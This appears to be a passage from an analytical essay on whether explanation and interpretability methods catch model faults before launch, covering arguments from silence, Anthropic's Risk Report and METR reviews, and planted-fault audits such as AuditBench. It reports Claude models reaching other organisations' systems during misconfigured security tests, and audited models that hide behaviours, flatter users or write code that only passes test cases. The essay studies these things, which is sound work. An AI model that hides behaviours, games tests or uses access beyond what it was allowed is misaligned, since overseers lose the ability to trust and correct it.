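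| Amazon's recruiting tool | Not reported | Probably, by comparing ratings of men and women | Unclear |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Comparisons of results between groups | Yes, these were ordinary tests | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model's remarks, then its internal activity | In part | No: still present at release |

Only the pneumonia case clearly qualifies, and even there the inspectors read a different model from the one they rejected. That case is enough to refute the strongest sceptical claim, that explanation methods never catch anything serious which other checks would miss. It can't show how often they do, because these cases are well known for making good stories or because someone wanted to promote a method, and nobody knows how many inspections found nothing.

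The pneumonia and Amsterdam cases also suggest that inspection is more likely to catch a model relying on something absurd than one relying on something sensible that happens to disadvantage a group. Anyone with medical knowledge could recognise on sight that the asthma rule was wrong. In Amsterdam, each part of the model could look reasonable while the total effect on a group was unfair. The two faults in the invented loan model differ in the same way.

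### Cancelled public systems

A list of abandoned projects might be a better source of faults caught before launch than a few famous stories. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Common reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, criticism from campaigners and journalists, and legal challenges.

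Most of these reasons don't require anyone to look inside a model. An agency can conclude that a system doesn't work by comparing its predictions with what happened, and a court can rule it unlawful because of how the agency used people's data. Even a cancellation before launch doesn't necessarily mean that developers caught a fault.

A simple count of systems cancelled before launch could be a misleading measure of the faults developers caught. In New Zealand, researchers had developed a model to predict which newborn babies were at risk of abuse. In 2015 officials proposed to test it by scoring babies and then following what happened to them, without intervening based on the scores. The social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study, objecting that these were children and not "lab rats". The model never went into use, so it would appear in the count, but Tolley objected to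 the experiment, and her objection would have applied equally to a model with no faults.

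## If inspection often worked, would outsiders have heard?

The survivorship objection relies on catches that nobody outside the company knows about. A sceptic can reply that if there were many such catches, some would have become public. Companies that sell explanation tools would mention them in advertising, researchers would publish them, and AI laboratories would want regulators to hear about them. If all these groups have so little to show, the sceptic concludes, inspection probably catches little.

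Historians call this an argument from silence. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) reviews several probabilistic models of such arguments and reports that, under all of them, absence of evidence is some evidence of absence, though usually very weak evidence. The usual retort, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is wrong if taken literally.

### When silence counts

One of those models comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who was writing about missing fossils. Wallach adapts it to archaeologists who dig at a site and find nothing from a certain period. Let α be the chance that they find a trace if there is one, and q the chance that a stray trace got there even though nobody lived on the site. If people did live there, the model assumes that they left traces. Finding nothing then favours an empty site over an inhabited one by a ratio of

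(1 − αq)/(1 − α)

If α and q are both 10%, which is realistic for rare fossils, the ratio is 1.1 to 1. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely before the search, the chance that the site was empty rises only from 50% to 52%. A careful excavation might have an α of 80%, which would make the ratio 4.6 to 1 and raise the chance to 82%.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew splits the chance of finding a written trace of an event into three parts: the chance that the author noticed the event, that the author recorded it, and that the record survived and reached today's historians. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains how quickly an argument from silence weakens as these probabilities fall. If each is 90%, silence raises the chance that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, silence raises it to less than 60%.

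Milstead extends this to second-hand silence. A Victorian critic argued that the early bishop Papias didn't know the Gospel of John, because the historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned it. That argument depends on six conditions, because Papias and Eusebius each had to notice the relevant fact and record it, and each record had to survive. If each condition has a 60% chance of being met, the argument has practically no force. Much of what outsiders know about catches is also second-hand. For example, they only know about the cheek detector that looked at the mouth because the company told some interviewers, who put it in their paper.

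People often don't check these conditions. Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. This reasoning works well for the sale of a star player, which sports reporters would cover within hours. Falling poverty gets relatively little coverage, and a data column that a bank deleted before launch gets even less.

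If companies never disclosed the problems that inspection caught, outsiders would be equally likely to hear of none whether there had been ten or ten thousand, so hearing of none would not be evidence about how often inspection worked. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way people observe something limits what they could have seen. Sober uses fishing as an example. If a net's holes let through every fish of ten inches or less, the net will bring up only longer fish, whether or not the lake is full of shorter ones.

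### A world with 200 catches and a world with 10

An archaeologist may want to know whether anyone was there at all, but the dispute about inspection is over how many problems it has caught. Each catch could become public, so hearing of none can be strong evidence that there haven't been many, even if any single catch would probably stay private.

If developers have made 200 catches, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of becoming public, the chance that outsiders have heard of none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. With only 10 catches, it is 0.995¹⁰, or 95%, so silence is about 2.6 times as likely as with 200. At a publication rate of 5%, the chances are 0.0035% with 200 catches and 60% with 10, which makes silence about 17,000 times as likely with 10.

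The record isn't completely silent, though. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project clearly counts as a catch, and a single published catch changes the result a great deal. It is 20 times as easy to get one from 200 candidates as from 10, so the ratio in favour of the smaller number falls by a factor of 20:

| Chance that a catch becomes public | Outsiders hear of none | Outsiders hear of exactly one |
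|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 to 1 for 10 catches | 17 to 1 for 200 catches |
| 0.5% | 2.6 to 1 for 10 | 7.7 to 1 for 200 |
| 1% | 6.7 to 1 for 10 | 3 to 1 for 200 |
| 2% | 46 to 1 for 10 | 2.3 to 1 for 10 |
| 5% | 17,000 to 1 for 10 | 850 to 1 for 10 |

A single known catch is evidence that there have been many catches if the publication rate is below about 1.6%, and evidence against it if the rate is higher.

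Nobody knows the rate at which catches become public, and this uncertainty weakens the sceptic's case more than one might expect. Suppose 0.5% and 5% seem equally likely. The average chance that outsiders hear of no catches is then 18% if there were 200 and 77% if there were 10. The ratio is only 4.2 to 1, much closer to the 2.6 for the low rate than to the 17,000 for the high one. The low rate dominates the average because 200 catches could plausibly all stay private at that rate. If outsiders hear of exactly one catch, the same calculation gives almost exactly even odds.

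Wallach describes a related complaint by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who thinks that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence, because its strength depends on background assumptions about which scientists may reasonably disagree. The publication rate is one such assumption. A sceptic who puts it at 5% and a defender who puts it at 0.5% can both calculate correctly from the same record and reach very different conclusions.

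### How likely is a catch to become public?

People with the best stories of faults caught by inspection often have reasons both to tell them and to keep quiet. Madsen and Yousefi, who study why people treat a failure to deny something as an admission, suggest that a source's silence often reflects conflicting motives. A vendor wants to advertise a fault it caught, but the faulty model belongs to a client who may not want anyone to know. The client would like credit for careful checks, but would have to admit that it nearly launched a model with a serious fault. Silence from either is less informative than silence from someone who could only gain by speaking.

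Researchers have weaker incentives than the sceptic assumes to report problems that inspection caught. Orgad and colleagues write that papers on interpretability (research into how models work) can be accepted for a new method alone, and that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

The sceptic's reply works best for AI laboratories. Only a few companies can read the internal activity of the most capable models, they inspect a small number of models, and they can regularly report what they find in their system cards, so the publication rate could be quite high. With an invented rate of 20%, silence would be about 18 times as likely after 2 catches as after 15. In lending, where feature importance scores are common and validation reports stay inside the bank, the rate might be 1 in 10,000. Silence would then be only 1.1 times as likely after 50 catches as after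 1,000, the same ratio as in the fossil example. Combining the two industries would make the silence of banks look much more informative than it is.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that the rate is low for ordinary explanation methods. Someone who inspects a model with a serious fault either finds the fault or misses it. The public record contains very few clear catches, but also few clear misses. None of the six public failures discussed earlier definitely involved a fault that an inspector had looked for and missed. If the lack of published catches showed that catches are rare, then by the same reasoning misses would seem to be rare too. Both could be true if hardly anyone inspected faulty models. But about 72 of the 118 British financial firms in the 2024 survey used explanation methods, and it would be surprising if they had almost never applied them to a model with a serious fault.

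The comparison isn't quite fair to the sceptic, because an inspector knows about a catch immediately, while a miss can become public only after someone else discovers the fault. Some of the British firms may also use the methods only after launch. Still, I find it easier to believe that these firms keep their inspection results to themselves than that they have had almost none. I guess that well under 1% of such catches are published. At that rate, hearing of one or none is poor evidence that catches are few.

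### The same few stories

Writers who want to show that explanation methods work tend to reuse the same examples, such as the asthma rule and Amazon's recruiting tool. This makes it look as if there are more known cases than there are, since ten articles about Amazon's tool still describe one project.

A sceptic could reasonably infer from the repeated examples that few other cases have been published, but the repetition is much weaker evidence about unpublished ones. Authors repeat what they have read, so they can't list catches that companies never disclosed, however many there are. A catch can also take two decades to become famous, as the asthma rule did, so a lack of famous catches from the past few years doesn't mean much yet.

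In some of the familiar stories, inspection may not have caught the flaw. Archaeologists have a similar problem with objects that end up in the wrong layer. Wallach gives the example of the Araba valley in Israel, where camel bones appear in substantial quantities only in layers from the last third of the tenth century BC. The researchers found a single fragment in a lower layer but didn't consider it enough to justify an earlier date. In Wallach's model, a find is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if it would be much less likely to turn up by accident than if the hypothesis were true. The story about Amazon's tool doesn't meet that standard, since an ordinary comparison of ratings could have led to the same story. The pneumonia case does, because the people involved have described how they found the rule.

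### Successes are selected too

When vendors and researchers publish, they choose what to show. Suppose a vendor inspects 100 models for its clients, and 34 of them have a serious fault. It catches 4 of the faults, misses 30, and raises 20 false alarms, which lead some clients to delete useful inputs. The vendor puts its two best catches on its website. A reader sees two successes and no failures, although the method caught only 12% of the faults and made some sound models worse.

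This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in incident databases. Combining the two sources would cancel the biases only if they were equally strong, which nobody has reason to expect.

Misleading inspections are even less likely to become public than failed ones, because the people involved may never realise they were misled. After the invented bank's inspector accepted the address variable, the board might hear that the model had passed inspection and decide not to pay someone to compare refusal rates between groups, which would have exposed the fault. The inspection would then have done more harm than good. If no consumer group ever studies the bank's decisions, nobody will know of a failure to report, and the inspector will remember the project for the collections column.

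### Does interpretability change decisions?

Researchers who study neural networks disagree about how useful their field has been in practice. Orgad and colleagues, who want the field's work to be judged by the decisions it improves, think successful examples make up a relatively small fraction of the literature. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but usually without crediting them with a change in how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models.

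Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers this reputation unfair. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus found a more accurate image network by using a new way of showing what such a network relied on. The later discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of models. Orgad and colleagues also use induction heads as an example.

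Part of the disagreement is over what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, such as the long study of how networks distribute their attention over a text. By this definition, interpretability has contributed to nearly every major advance in the field. A critic who counts only formal methods would credit it with far fewer.

Neither side has much evidence about catches. Potts's examples of success are mostly improvements to models, and a method can help design a better network without ever stopping a bad one from launching. The citation study, in contrast, would miss an engineer who deletes a leaky column after looking at Shapley values. The explanation method changed a decision, but the engineer didn't write a paper that could cite it.

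Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety, and had no safety success from inspection to point to. Safety gains seem to have come mostly from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and building the surrounding software well. The main example is the GPT-4o update that flattered users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and instructions. "As far as the public knows", Potts writes, no analysis of the network's internal workings provided a warning or helped with the repair.

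This is an argument from silence by someone who hoped for the opposite conclusion. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, argue that under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. Potts knows the field and had every reason to look for an example, so failing to find one is stronger evidence than if a journalist had failed. The lack of any reported warning from such a tool in the GPT-4o case is also fairly informative, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its checks and would probably have mentioned one. But companies write such accounts after public failures, and they usually publish none for a model whose faults they removed before launch.

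Potts was also writing in August 2025, a month before Anthropic published its inspection of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. That inspection wasn't a catch either, but it is closer to a safety success than anything Potts could cite at the time.

If a livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting such tests to break down as the stakes rise. Orgad and colleagues are similarly cautious about the present, saying that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort.

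### What Anthropic had withheld

Private evidence can make a company's checks look worse, as it did in one case in Anthropic's recent reporting, though the survivorship objection can suggest that it would make them look better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, assesses, among other things, the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them.

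METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader who had assumed that the missing passages were reassuring would have been wrong.

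This monitoring tracks what models do, so the finding is not direct evidence about explanation methods. It also comes from a single review, which METR calls relatively lightweight. But defenders of inspection tend to neglect the possibility that the private files contain missed faults and weak checks as well as faults that were caught, and this review is a real example.

The report also makes an argument from silence. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have undiscovered severe and pervasive misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. Not having found such misalignment in earlier models is good evidence only if the company would probably have found it had it been there. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so in Wallach's terms, α may be low.

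Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR says its own conclusions were all kept. But a vetoed review would probably have left no public trace, so the public reviews may also have been selected for being favourable. For a later review, METR had more data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

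Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several awkward disclosures from Anthropic's August report, including a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. In July, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that someone had mistakenly set up with internet access. Staff found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

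That count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic didn't know about the fourth incident until August, so nobody had been withholding it from the public before then.

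## How well do explanation methods find faults planted on purpose?

Planted-fault tests avoid the problem of missing cases, because the researchers know how many faults there are and don't have to guess a publication rate. If they plant 50 faults and inspectors find 20, the 30 misses are counted and the success rate is 40%.

The result covers only part of the detection share, because it doesn't measure whether developers use the method or act on what they learn. It also applies only to the kind of fault the researchers planted. Suppose inspectors find 90% of one kind of fault and 10% of another. They would find 74% of all faults if the first kind made up four-fifths of real ones, and 26% if it made up one-fifth.

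A success rate should also be compared with a baseline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Similarly, inspectors may find most planted faults with an explanation method (raw detection) but do almost as well without it. The difference between the two rates (gain) is the better guide to marginal catches.

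### A tag, a stripe and a blur

By 2022, several papers had used explanation methods to expose shortcuts in image networks. In a well-known example, LIME showed that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But in other studies, people struggled to find such shortcuts with the same kinds of method. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether success depended on knowing the shortcut in advance.

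They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and tell apart ten breeds of dog. For the faulty versions, they added a marker (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty, so the network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

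They then checked that the fault was there by adding the marker to images that a network had put in other classes and counting how often its answer changed to the marked class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every marker.

Adebayo and colleagues examined these networks with four heatmap methods. They scored how similar pairs of heatmaps looked, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

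- **Known signal:** a faulty network's heatmap for an image with the marker, against an ideal map that highlights only the marker. A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal:** a faulty network's heatmap for an image without the marker, against a sound network's. A high score is bad, because the inspector sees nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a sound network's heatmap for an image with the marker, against a faulty network's. A high score is bad, because the inspector may suspect a sound network.

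The scores for the hand X-rays were:

| Marker and comparison | Three gradient-based methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

An inspector who suspected the tag and had an image containing it could see from the heatmaps that the network relied on it. The heatmaps did not reveal the blur, even to an inspector who suspected it and had a blurred image. Guided Backprop was the best method for confirming a known tag, but also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

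The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning of an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps looked quite different. This difference would rarely help in practice, because an inspector has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a heatmap of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag.

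They also tested TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. When the researchers chose the planted faults as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, faulty and sound networks looked alike. A third type of method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. With a faulty network, more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class, which could make the network look more trustworthy than a sound one.

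### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same team asked 200 people to assess the dog-breed networks. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told that the network might rely on an irrelevant signal and others were not. They saw the network's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

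| What participants saw | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told | Sound, not told | Sound, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had been told about possible signals and were given TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judged all three methods ineffective against unknown signals.

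The explanations do seem to have had a small effect on the ratings. Participants who hadn't been told gave the faulty network a 3 with any of the explanations and a 4 without. With heatmaps or TCAV, they also rated it one point below the sound network. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a manager facing a launch deadline probably wouldn't delay the launch because an inspector was undecided.

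This result may be too pessimistic for models that use tabular data. The inspector of the invented bank's loan model didn't need to suspect the collections column in advance, because Shapley values rank every input by name. An image network's inputs are pixels, so ranking them wouldn't identify a hospital tag by name.

### Bugs triggered by a fork or a smiley

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 bugs in an image network. One bug often made the network label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada, and another made it label any image containing a smiley as a bullfrog. They first gave 16 heatmap methods the easy task of highlighting the trigger, such as the fork or smiley, in images that already contained it. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture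 without using the network.

Tools that generate images to provoke a particular answer did better, and they don't require anyone to have a picture of the trigger. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowdworkers in this benchmark identified the trigger 49% of the time when choosing from eight options, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers came from people who had recognised it. Real inspectors would find this harder because they don't get a list of eight possible faults that includes the right one.

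### Can people notice a mistake when they see how the model works?

In both studies, researchers trained a fault into a network. Other experiments have tested whether people notice a model's mistakes while using it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight features. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these two prices than people who couldn't.

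The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartments. In one, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had earlier. In another, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

Those participants were members of the public. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the medical news site MDedge, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Both groups read nine descriptions of patients and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

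Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary AI and its explanations than without AI. With deliberately biased AI models, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not reduce the harm, even though they showed the bias. For example, University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

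These experiments are closer to everyday use of a model than to pre-launch inspection. Participants judged one apartment or patient at a time and tried to get that case right, whereas a validator has to decide whether anyone should use the model and can compare many cases. Still, the clinicians had relevant expertise, and those shown an explanation that pointed to the problem did no better than colleagues shown none.

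### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have since run planted-fault tests on language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams look for a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. The model had learned to give whatever responses the scoring system used in its training would rate highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this.

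This was raw detection of one fault. Even if we treat the teams as four independent attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 19% to 99%. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the teams used several techniques, including a tool that reads internal activity, so the result doesn't show how much that tool added. A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards.

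AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the same test many times with different tools. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some constantly flatter users or promote themselves. Others misbehave only in certain situations, for example by inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. None of the models discloses its planted behaviour when asked directly.

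The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internal activity. It used a second AI to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Much of the gain came from automating the search, since a basic version in which the investigator wrote the openings itself was no better than chat alone.

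Five of the tools read or altered the models' internal activity. The 56 models fall into four equal groups by training. In the group easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference in the second group and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the other two. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Some gains were much larger than that average. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into labelled features. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, it found the scepticism in 14. But the two best prompting tools, which did not read internal activity,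 each reached 15.

Sometimes a tool revealed good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

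Planted behaviour may be unusually easy for these tools to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They could still establish the right answers by editing a prompt, running the model again and seeing what changed.

In one case, Google's Gemma model gave the wrong range for a function in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it only once in 30 responses. The researchers' system, CHIVE, automatically found and investigated thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations with users.

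They then tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict if an edit to a prompt would substantially change the behaviour. It read the original conversation and estimated the probability of such a change. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in words. They scored its predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rated an edit that substantially changed the behaviour above one that didn't.

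For 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, the score was 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The researchers also found no gain from the tools when they studied a second model, used other AI predictors, or tried to improve how the predictor used the tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

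The result is more convincing because Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles and had no obvious reason to want them to fail. It also suggests why the tools do better with planted behaviour. Training a model to have one odd habit can leave traces throughout its internal activity, even in conversations about other things, so an inspector can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. In the Gemma example, the cause was already in the conversation, and the predictor needed the link between the parameter names and the mistake. The tools rarely supplied such links. The natural-language autoencoder stated the link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

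The study tested only tools that read a model's internal activity without altering it. By contrast, Anthropic suppressed some patterns of activity when it examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised tests. Most of the behaviours in the study were also simple, such as coding mistakes. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with simply reading the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

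### False alarms

Success rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, because an investigator who reported a fault in every model would never miss a faulty one. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. It also doesn't penalize the investigator for the nine or more wrong guesses in each run, which a company would have to check. One tool, which altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, often made them produce false confessions of misbehaviour. The tool reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

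Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, included sound models as well as flawed ones. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies, each with a planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, inspected the models by submitting invented patients and examining the predictions. It had no access to the models' internals or to real patients' outcomes. From the predictions, it wrote an approximate formula for each model and a list of problems.

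The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same flawed model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A short program the researchers wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the program, though. Both it and the language model were told which three kinds of flaw to look for, but the program was also given a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to supply the medical knowledge itself.

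The language model also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help a busy reviewer. But the language model also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on sound models, and in 11 of those 21, the first problem listed wasn't in the model. A reviewer who always trusted the first item would delay many sound models.

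False alarms matter more in practice than in a typical test because serious faults are probably less common among real models. Suppose a method flags 90% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, three in four flags are correct. If one real model in ten has a serious fault, inspecting 1,000 models produces 90 correct flags and 270 false ones, so one in four is correct.

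### Raw detection and gain

The table shows how many faults inspectors found separately from how much the method added. A dash means the test did not measure a detection rate.

| Test | Raw detection | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, participants not told | – | Predictions only | Rating of the faulty network one point lower |
| Casper and colleagues, heatmaps | – | Edge detector | Little or none |
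| Same benchmark, crowdworkers | 49% | Random guessing | 36.5 points |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | – | Same predictions, formula hidden | Negative at first |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI | – | Same predictions, no explanation | None |
| Auditing game of 2025 | 3 of 4 teams | – | Not known |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | Chat alone | 22.5 points, without reading internals |
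| Sheshadri and colleagues, tools using internals, easiest group | 46.9% | Chat alone | 6.7 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | – | Conversation alone | None |
| Liu and Yang | 96% of runs | Purpose-written program | None |

The highest detection rates come from tests that didn't measure how much explanations improved detection. This helps explain how supporters and sceptics can both cite good experiments. Supporters can point to the three teams that found the hidden objective, and sceptics to the clinicians whom explanations didn't help. Inspecting explanations is justified only if it catches faults that would otherwise be missed, so tests that compare detection with and without explanations matter more here, and most of them favour the sceptics.

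### From the test to a real launch

Real faults may well be harder to find than planted ones. Liu and Yang's planted flaws were large. In subgroups whose risk was underestimated, for instance, the predicted risk was about 8%, where the original model would have predicted 20%. Inspectors in most of these tests also knew there might be a fault to find.

How well tools find a planted fault also depends on how researchers plant it. Szablewski and colleagues trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The success of tools that use internal activity still varied widely with the training method. The tools often did worse when the quirk was mixed into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.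 They usually did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. AuditBench shows a similar spread. Averaged over all tools, its investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

None of these tests planted a fault quite like the address variable in the loan model. The underestimated subgroups come closest, and GPT-6 Astra found them in all 24 runs. But the researchers defined those subgroups by the model's own inputs, such as age and blood pressure. The loan model has no input for recent immigration, just as Amsterdam's model had none for gender, so even an exact description of the loan model wouldn't show whom it harms.

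Other features of the tests could make explanation methods look worse than they are. Only 51 of Adebayo and colleagues' 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and the crowdworkers had no stake in the network they were studying. AuditBench's investigator could write only 25,000 tokens, perhaps 19,000 words. A bank's validator may have weeks, access to the training data, and colleagues who know what the columns mean. A test with real validators would be more informative, and a firm could run one by planting faults in the models its validators review.

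The tools are also changing quickly. Adebayo and colleagues' results apply to methods available by 2022 and are weak evidence of how well a language model that can query a network thousands of times would find faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer technique, in which an auditor briefly trains a model on a small, fixed set of examples to bring out hidden behaviour. It works in controlled settings even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

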